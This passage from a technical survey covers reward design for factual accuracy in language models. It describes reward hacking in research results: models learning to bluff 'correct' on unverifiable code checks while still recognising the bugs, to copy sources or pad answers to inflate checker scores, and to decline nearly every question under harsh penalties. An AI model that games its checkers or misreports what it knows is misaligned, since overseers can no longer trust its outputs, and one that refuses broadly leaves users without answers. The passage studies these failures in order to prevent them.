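The benefit was smaller in a larger model. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The drawback was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B without documents, which abstained on 68.5% of questions and whose right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

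Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions a reward of 1 on the questions the model had failed 256 times. With documents, wrong answers stayed almost unchanged at 18.9% and right ones fell slightly to 42.1%. With the simpler reward, the model already seems to learn most of what this extra information could teach it.

### Checking the reasoning as well

KnowRL adds a check on the chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims and compares each one with passages from a knowledge base. The total reward is

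R = format (1 or −1) + answer (2, 1 or −1) + share of reasoning claims supported.

A right answer in the correct format, with half of its reasoning supported, earns 3.5. An abstention with the same reasoning earns 2.5, and a wrong answer earns 0.5.

The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested on 300 SimpleQA questions. Ren and colleagues also trained the model with TruthRL's reward and with altered versions of their own reward.

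| Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 20.3 | 78.0 |
| TruthRL | 1.3 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| KnowRL without the reasoning check | 2.0 | 37.3 | 60.7 |
| KnowRL | 1.7 | 40.7 | 57.7 |
| KnowRL, abstention earns −1 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 78.7 |

KnowRL cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points, entirely by replacing them with abstentions. The model got five of the 300 questions right both before and after training. After training, it still answered far too often. The reward favored answering only when the chance of being right was above 2/3, and fewer than 3% of the model's answers were right, so it should have declined nearly every question.

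The reward for abstaining mattered much more than the reasoning check. When an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model abstained more at first but then learned to guess. Removing the reasoning check changed the SimpleQA results by only three points. On a Chinese version of the test, the model gave fewer wrong answers without the check (41.0%) than with it (58.3%). When the model was rewarded for supported reasoning but not for its final answer, it gave slightly more wrong answers on SimpleQA than before training.

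Li and Ng score the reasoning sentence by sentence and do not reward abstention. A hallucination detector compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. A response's reward is the average sentence score plus 1 if the final answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Eight wrong answers to one question can therefore receive different rewards, so the policy can still learn from them.

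Their method, FSPO, then corrects the advantage of individual sentences within each response. If a response has an advantage of +0.8, its contradicted sentences get −0.8 and all its other sentences keep +0.8. If the advantage is −0.8, the supported sentences get +0.8 and the rest keep −0.8. Unlike both versions of FaithRL, FSPO reinforces a supported sentence even when the response as a whole has a negative advantage.

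Li and Ng used FSPO to train models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval, where the model judges which of two answers is correct, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval than GRPO with only the answer reward, so reinforcement learning on a base model does not by itself explain all of the gain. But the final answer still earns 1 or 0, which gives the model no reason to decline a question it would probably get wrong.

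### Collapse into refusal

A model can also learn to decline every question. This happened to TruthRL when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a program that looked for an exact match. On CRAG, the model then abstained on 96.4% of questions and got essentially none right. The program had marked many right answers as wrong because their wording differed from the reference. If a model is right 80% of the time but the program accepts only half of its right answers, the model appears to be right 40% of the time, which is below the threshold of 1/2.

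An excessive penalty can have the same effect even when the checker is accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model abstained on 2% of test problems at the start, and 70.1% of its answers to training problems were right. Answering and abstaining would therefore earn the same average reward at λ = 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34.

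| Penalty λ | Threshold λ/(1 + λ) | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | at least 99% (both runs) |

With the largest penalty, the model declined even the problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training, so it seems to have learned to decline in general rather than to judge each problem separately. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty can move the model back toward answering.

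The run with a penalty of 2.9 shows how a model can avoid learning to abstain on every problem. Its initial accuracy of 70% was below the threshold of 75%, so abstaining earned more reward than answering at first. But training also made its answers more accurate, and accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still attempting most problems. By the end, it declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and only 1% of the others. With a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering, well short of the 90% threshold.

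Other studies, including *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), also vary these rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov report a similar pattern in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), where a model abstained too much temporarily under one penalty and permanently under a harsher one. They also cite *KARL* (2026), which found that a fixed reward for the three outcomes can make early abstention permanent. KARL therefore lets the model explore answers in one stage and teaches it when to abstain in another.

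These results suggest using a checker that recognizes different wordings of a right answer, setting the penalty low enough for the model's current accuracy, and raising it only after accuracy improves.

### When bluffing is the safe choice

Bottman and Oblomkov mostly study the reverse situation, in which a model gets the guaranteed reward for a confident claim that the checker cannot test. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct". The model earns r for a confirmed bug and b for every answer of "correct", even when the function has a bug.

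When a function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, an honest attempt earns p · r on average. The basic prediction is that the model will keep making honest attempts if p · r is greater than b.

Two small code models with a p of about 0.7 largely fit this prediction. When p · r was 0.95 times b or less, both ended up calling at least 97% of buggy functions correct. At twice b, one model identified 74% of the bugs and the other 66%. At three times b, these figures rose to 93% and 87%, but the models also called about half of the correct functions buggy.

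As in the math experiment, p can rise during training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic problems with b = 0.6, r = 0.737 and an initial p of 0.77. At that starting value, an honest attempt earned 0.57 on average, slightly less than the bluff. All four models became less honest at first, but they kept making some honest attempts and got better at them. By the end of training p was about 0.865, so an honest attempt earned 0.64, and the models gave the honest answer on 68% to 85% of the problems where a bluff was possible.

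In a control experiment, an honest attempt had a random 77% chance of earning r, whether or not it was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the models had no incentive to improve, and all four ended up bluffing almost every time. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe could still tell the two kinds of problem apart in models that had learned to bluff on these problems, so training had changed what the models reported more than what they could recognize.

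Starting with a generous reward for confirmed answers and cutting it later also helped. On harder logic problems, models trained this way ended up 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models given the lower reward from the beginning.

None of these experiments used factual questions, but a factual checker that passes every claim it cannot test rewards bluffing in much the same way. Binary RAR does not penalize invented details that its passages do not mention, so it could teach a policy to add them.

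### Attaching confidence to each claim

Declining a whole question makes little sense when the answer would contain thirty facts and the model knows twenty of them. *Only Say What You Know* compares methods for long answers, and a baseline that either answered or abstained did much worse than the untrained models. The paper's method lets a model leave out the parts it is unsure of.

The training data starts with a reasoning model's answer to each prompt. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step is labeled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that rests on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new.

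Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the shorter answer on its own. The smaller models are then distilled, with a larger model that had the same training guiding them token by token on their own responses. No step uses a factuality reward. The scores are F1@K, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before | Whole-answer abstention | Step labels | Step labels and distillation |
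|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | – |

Even without distillation, the step labels beat Binary RAR by three to five points on each of these models. The labels help only if the model acts on them. When Qwen3-14B learned to write them but kept its original answers, its average was 68.0, barely above its starting score. Relabeling unreliable steps as reliable during generation made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. The full method shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63% but their reasoning by at most 13%.

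*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, a method in which the model reasons about a question, lists the claims it could make and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a label. A developer can then drop every claim below a chosen confidence before the model writes the final answer.

After supervised fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning that teaches the format, CURE trains confidence and accuracy separately. It trains confidence with DPO. A larger model raises the confidence levels of supported claims in a response and lowers those of unsupported ones, and the corrected response is preferred over the original. Because both versions contain the same claims, the model can learn only from the difference in confidence.

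CURE trains for accuracy using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each supported claim minus a penalty of 0.6 for every claim. A supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported. With a penalty of 1, even a supported claim would add nothing, and in the experiments this setting made the model too cautious and lowered recall. Because the reward is a sum, it strongly favors long answers. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 3, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 15. To prevent padding, CURE instead gives −1 to any response that fails a check for relevance, verifiability or consistency with its own reasoning. This stage changes only the probabilities of the claims, not those of the confidence statements.

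Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding a term to the reward that favors accurate confidence, 1 − (z − c)², where z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. After training, about 95% of the stated confidence levels were above 0.9. If 84% of claims are supported, always stating 0.95 instead of 0.84 lowers the reward by about 0.01 per claim, while replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one raises it by about 1.9. GRPO compares whole responses with different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh the small penalty for overconfidence.

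The table shows factual precision for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each stage, alongside Meta's reward for precision and relevance from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

| Training | FactBench | LongFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward | 77.1 | 79.4 | 47.1 |
| CURE after learning the format | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| CURE after confidence training | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| CURE, complete | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

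Most of the improvement after the format stage came from the confidence training, which did not directly reward accurate claims. The comparison with Meta's method is less reliable, because Liu and Wang checked CURE's own list of claims but used VeriScore to extract claims from the finished answers of the model trained with Meta's method.

The confidence levels are only moderately informative. The complete model gives a supported FactBench claim higher confidence than an unsupported one about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for confidence estimates taken from the untrained model's token probabilities. On biographies, the figure fell slightly, from 69% to 68%. Filtering by confidence can therefore raise precision, but it will also remove many true claims and keep some false ones.

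## Keeping answers complete and readable

A model that drops its doubtful claims becomes more accurate but tells the reader less. After training for factual consistency, answers may get shorter, leave out content the reader needs, copy the source word for word, or become dull and hard to read. Each of these four problems needs its own measure, though researchers often treat them as one. A reward that prevents one problem can make another worse.

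### A measure for each loss

| Loss | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Words or claims per answer | Ignores whether the lost text was useful |
| Missing content | Share of a list of needed points that the answer covers | Depends on the quality of the list |
| Copying | Share of words copied from the source, and length of the copied passages | Ignores close paraphrase |
| Weaker style or creativity | How often judges prefer the answer to another one; variety of wording | Depends on the judge's taste |

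Length is the easiest sign of a complete, readable answer to measure, but the least informative. RLEF's summaries, for example, got shorter, but raters found them better at capturing the main idea.

Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extract this list from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings are rescaled to 0–1 and combined into a weight. Coverage is the total weight of the facts in the answer divided by the total weight of the list. For example, the list for Mary I of England might have one fact of weight 1, about how she returned to the line of succession, and four facts of weight 0.25 each about her childhood. An answer with only the childhood facts would contain 80% of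 the facts but have a weighted coverage of 50%.

The number of claims in an answer is a poor measure of its completeness. On LongFact, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B both made just over five claims for every fact on Jafari and colleagues' lists, but GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of the facts and Qwen2.5-7B covered 34.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per fact and covered 44.4%, only 1.8 points more than GPT-4o-mini, and its precision was ten points lower.

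A fixed list of yes-or-no points cannot account for different answers that are equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient, where two equally good answers can name different dishes. Such a list also doesn't check order, so a history with every milestone in the wrong place would pass.

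For copying, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two standard formulas. If an answer of length |A| contains copied fragments f of length |f|, then

copy share = Σ|f| / |A| and copy density = Σ|f|² / |A|.

A 20-word answer with copied fragments of 10, 4 and 2 words has a copy share of 16/20 = 0.8 and a density of 120/20 = 6. If it had instead picked up 16 single words from different places, the copy share would still be 0.8 but the density would also be only 0.8. (Many papers call the copy share "coverage", which invites confusion with coverage of content.)

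Style is the hardest to measure. Most studies have a language model choose the better of two answers. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, also count how many of a story's two-, three- and four-word sequences are unique. They tested methods meant to reduce hallucination while the model writes, without any training. Having the model question its own draft made stories about 2% to 8% more varied by this measure, while subtracting an early layer's predictions from a later layer's made them about 2% to 8% less varied.

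### Faithful because it copies

A summarizer that copies whole phrases makes few errors, so a method can raise faithfulness simply by causing more copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) showed how to distinguish this from a real improvement. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a set of news sentences with headlines, by how much each headline copies, then split them into quarters and trained a separate BART model on each. None of these four control models was trained specifically for faithfulness, and they differed only in how much they had learned to copy. Three annotators checked each model's headlines for 200 articles.

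| Control model | Copy share (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |

Plotted against each other, the two columns form a curve that shows how much faithfulness copying alone can buy. A method improves on this only if it lies above the curve at its own copy share. Straight lines between the four points give the following comparison:

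| System | Copy share (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Curve at that copy share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Training on supported words | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and the third system learns only from words that the DAE checker marks as supported. Both beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but neither did better than a control model with the same copy share. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, the third system did beat the control at the same copy share. With 200 articles, differences of a point or two mean little, so the safest conclusion is that these methods had not shown a gain beyond what copying explains.

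The selector takes the headlines from the four control models, discards those that fail a checker, and picks the one that copies least. When Ladhak and colleagues replaced the checker with human judgments, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful with a copy share of only 64%. The models could therefore readily produce faithful rewordings, but the selector needed a way to identify them.

Reinforcement learning can exploit copying far more aggressively. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study long answers based on retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are mostly copied, and let s_copied and s_own be the rates at which the checker accepts copied sentences and the model's own. Then

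reward = s_own + ρ · (s_copied − s_own).

In one set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others were unsupported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, "empty" sentences are ones the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the answer contains the expected short answers. All figures except length are percentages.

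| Training | Supported | Copy share | Words | Empty | Refused | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO produced nearly perfect faithfulness scores and 14-word answers that were mostly copied. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty led the model to decline most questions.

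Authored-Sentence Credit is a method that gives no credit to a sentence that is copied, empty or unsupported. It also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from appearing in a good answer. Across five sets of questions, the error rate in the model's own sentences fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the number of these sentences that were supported rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Refusals almost disappeared, which is a drawback when the passages don't contain the answer. The method compares only wording, so it treats a close paraphrase as original.

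Long and colleagues instead train models to copy more, arguing that in medicine a quotation is its own evidence. They used DPO on 365 training questions, with high-copying answers as the preferred ones. On FaithEval, where the supplied passages contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions according to the passage, compared with 80.2% for a method trained on 18,000 examples. Answers made by reordering copied sentences often read badly, so the preference data also included answers that a model had revised for fluency. Copying is a drawback when the reader wants an explanation rather than a quotation.

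### Three attempts to stop answers shrinking

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer a reward of 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Qwen3-4B's claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2 on questions about a supplied document and from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies. These results already include the first of three remedies they tried:

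- **Information-density penalty.** A language model judges how informative the answer is. A bare answer loses 0.2, a somewhat fuller one loses 0.1 and a comprehensive one loses nothing.
- **Win rate.** The answer earns a bonus if a judge finds it better and more informative than the untrained model's answer.
- **Claim ratio.** The answer earns a score equal to its number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, up to a maximum of 1.

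The density penalty kept accuracy fairly stable, but answers stayed short. This is unsurprising, since a bare answer with no errors still earns 0.8, while a comprehensive one with a single error earns nothing from its claims. The win rate didn't raise the number of claims either. Wang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The claim ratio produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the three on every long-answer test.

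The accuracy figures make the shorter answers look better than they are, because a refusal contains no claims and counts as fully correct. The trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography questions. The study also didn't measure coverage, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost text was important.

### Rewarding the points a question calls for

The same group then replaced these general measures with a checklist for each question. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of required and optional points, which a third model merged into one list of at most 25. The checklist score C works as follows:

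- While any required point is missing, C = 0.8 × the share of required points covered.
- Once all are present, C = 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered.

Optional points cannot make up for a missing required point. With five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four required points and every optional one scores 0.64, while an answer that covers all five required points and one optional one scores 0.85.

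The paper compared five rewards, using the same 4,000 training prompts, GRPO settings and judges for each. G is 1 if the answer is grounded, meaning it contains no unsupported factual sentence, and 0 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's.

| Name | Reward |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding with general bonuses | G + 0.1 · log(1 + F) + 0.1 · B |
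| Grounding and checklist | 0.5 · G + 0.5 · C |
| Soft combination | 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · B |
| Checklist only | C |

The second reward adapts Meta's by replacing precision with an all-or-nothing verdict. The next table averages results from four tests of long answers. Two provide a source document or reference text in the prompt or search results for checking, and the other two are based on biographies. The last two columns cover tasks unlike those used in training. CL-bench tests whether the model can use new material in its prompt, with results marked against a checklist. The writing column gives the share of the model's creative pieces that a judge preferred to a fixed model's.

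| Model and reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| With general bonuses | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Soft combination | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
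| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| With general bonuses | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Soft combination | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

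The grounding-only reward nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers but cut coverage by more than a quarter and halved its creative-writing score. The checklist-only reward did the reverse. Only the soft combination improved both models on grounding, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing, although Qwen gained just one percentage point on CL-bench.

In two cases, the number of claims would have been a misleading measure of coverage. With general bonuses, Qwen made more claims than before training but covered less of what the questions required. With the soft combination, the DeepSeek model made fewer claims than before training but covered more.

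Most of Qwen's average loss of coverage under the grounding-only reward came from one test, biographies written from memory. Coverage there fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 under all five rewards, so the choice of reward cannot explain the drop. On the other three tests, average coverage was 0.48 before training, 0.43 with grounding only and 0.65 with the soft combination. Without the biographies, the trade-off is still present but milder than in the main figures, and the checklist helps more. The two judges also disagreed widely in places, scoring the untrained Qwen model's coverage at 0.82 and 0.36 on one test.

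Under the soft combination, an answer with one unsupported sentence can earn at most 0.5, even if it covers every point and wins the comparison. A fully grounded answer that covers nothing on the checklist earns the same. Unlike the grounding-only reward, the soft combination still separates good answers from poor ones when all of them contain an error or none does, because it includes the checklist. Wang and colleagues also had to penalize very short answers, because in early runs the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

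### When the checklist takes over

Rewarding a model only for covering checklist points can ruin its answers by making them too long. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using the weighted share of checklist points covered as the only reward. Answers became nearly four times as long. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general items to every checklist, that the answer should be correct and contain nothing unnecessary, raised the preference rate only to 4.3%.

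Their alternative, FORK, combines checklist coverage with a stricter kind of precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each checklist point has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, so a very low value for either pulls the reward down.

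| Training | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to untrained | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Checklist only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the added coverage, and its answers were preferred far more often. The checklist-only reward did less harm on science questions, where its win rate was 38.6%. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the same kind of reward improved creative writing. Extra material may do little harm in a story, but a patient with a medical question has to read through it.

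### Paying for good writing only when nothing is wrong

Checklists don't measure style. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, reward it directly, but only in answers where a detector finds no hallucination. They trained the detector, itself a Qwen3-4B model, to mark unsupported passages and to judge which of two pieces is better written. Its verdicts give the reward:

- No unsupported passage: 1 + writing reward
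- Otherwise: −(length of the unsupported passages / length of the answer)

An answer with a tenth of its text marked as unsupported gets a reward of −0.1, however well written it is. If the reward were the average of a faithfulness score and a writing score, each with a maximum of 1, that answer could get 0.45 with perfect writing. A faithful answer with the lowest writing score would get 0.5, so training would favor the faithful answer only slightly.

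HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training. Creative writing makes up 95% of the prompts at the start, about 69% at the halfway point and 5% at the end. Summarization and questions about documents replace it. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the percentage of answers with a detected hallucination, and the last two show scores on Arena-Hard's creative and general prompts.

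| Training | Summaries | Document questions | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |
| HARPO, tasks mixed evenly over time | 4.1 | 1.2 | 23.7 | – |
| HARPO, creative writing last | 9.6 | 1.7 | 34.3 | – |

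HARPO was better than the untrained model in all four columns. The order of the tasks mattered as much as the reward. With the same reward but a constant mix of tasks, the hallucination rate in summaries was 4.1%, no better than with the plain average. When creative writing came last, the rate was higher than before training.

Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured hallucination rates with the same detector that supplied the reward. On human-labeled summaries, the detector caught only 61% of those with a hallucination, so the true rates are probably higher. HARPO also trained on creative writing, while *From Refuse to Richness* used it to test performance on an unfamiliar task, so their writing gains aren't comparable.

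### Choosing the settings

A developer has four main controls over these losses. Factual precision can rise even when one is badly set, so the warning signs appear in the other measures.

| Choice | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the KL penalty | Answers shrink or copying rises early in training | Factual precision barely changes |
| Weight on relevance | Judges prefer the old answers although precision has risen | Judges prefer the new answers although they contain more errors |
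| Weight on coverage | Checklist scores fall as precision rises | Answers grow several times longer and precision falls |
| Share of creative and general tasks | Scores on those tasks fall | Hallucination rises on tasks with a source |

The KL penalty is the simplest to adjust, and for Binary RAR, raising its weight was enough to keep answers informative. But in Pham and colleagues' experiments, refusals rose even with the penalty. Developers should therefore track refusals separately from length.

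A relevance term cannot be relied on to restore missing content. Meta's relevance bonus made judges much more favorable without adding claims to the answers. Restoring content takes a coverage term, preferably with a checklist for each question and a penalty for unnecessary text. If creative or general skills still decline, HARPO's results suggest adding those tasks to the training mix and putting most of them early in training.

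## Dealing with errors in the reward

Training on a factuality reward treats the checker's verdicts as correct, but real checkers reject some consistent texts and pass some inconsistent ones. Let t be the probability that a consistent text passes and f the probability that an inconsistent one does, so a perfect checker would have t = 1 and f = 0. Both rates affect training, but it matters more whether the policy can learn which inconsistent texts pass.

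### Where wrong verdicts come from

Some reward errors come from missing evidence. A web search can miss the only page that supports an obscure claim, and then VeriScore fails the claim while Binary RAR passes it. Checkers that can read only part of a long document at a time can also miss evidence, even when the source document is available. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran one checker on whole documents and then on the same documents cut into pieces. When a claim drew its wording from more than one piece, cutting up the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change occurred less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

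A language-model judge can also rely on its memory when it should use the document. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score summaries against Wikipedia articles, after altering some of the articles to contain a false statement. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the article was unaltered, and in 3.1% when the article was altered and the unsupported summary was the true one.

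Claim extraction adds errors of its own. If the extractor attributes a film to the wrong actor, the checker will correctly reject a claim that the response never made.

Factual consistency checkers make errors both when a claim's wording differs from the source and when it matches closely. Godbole and Jia measured this overlap by counting how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the document. All five checkers they tested tended to reject supported claims with low overlap. When overlap was high, the checkers detected only about half of the errors in summaries and long answers. A reward based on such a checker favors copying and often fails to penalize a wrong detail inside a copied sentence.

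Ramprasad and Wallace also found that scores respond to style. They appended phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. This raised scores from the entailment classifier SummaC and three specially trained checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. In an extreme case, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

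To test how much the scores depend on such surface features, they trained a small classifier only on features like word overlap. All six checkers did worst on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong.

### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact now contains 29,320 human-labeled test claims. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, (t + 1 − f)/2, averaged over the 11 datasets. In November 2026 the best published average was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached the same figure in *GauntletScore* by combining three commercial models in a system that their company sells. The leading systems scored about 90% on REVEAL but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains long answers to specialists' questions.

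Judges with the same average accuracy can make very different kinds of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which output a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. One of these, Perplexity's Decider, and the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% on RAGTruth.

| Checker | Test | t | f | t − f |
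|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | LLM-AggreFact | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| One of its three models alone | LLM-AggreFact | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Decider | RAGTruth | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| gpt-6-sol | RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

As a reward, Decider would pass nearly a third of the responses with unsupported content, while gpt-6-sol would fail more than a quarter of the responses without any. Decider is far cheaper to run during training. Checking all 2,675 responses cost $0.09 with Decider, at about 0.3 seconds per call, and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol, at about 2 seconds per call. In spotting contradictions of real-world facts without a source to check against, Decider had a balanced accuracy of 78.9% and gpt-6-sol 81.6%.

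Some apparent checker errors are really mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined summaries to which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label, but one that differed from the original. Two of the researchers agreed with the models in 71% of these cases on one dataset and 87% on another. They could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, but a checker that scores 80% is probably somewhat more accurate than that.

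### Random error and error that depends on style

Suppose that a policy's answers are consistent a share q of the time. Its average reward is

q · t + (1 − q) · f = f + (t − f) · q.

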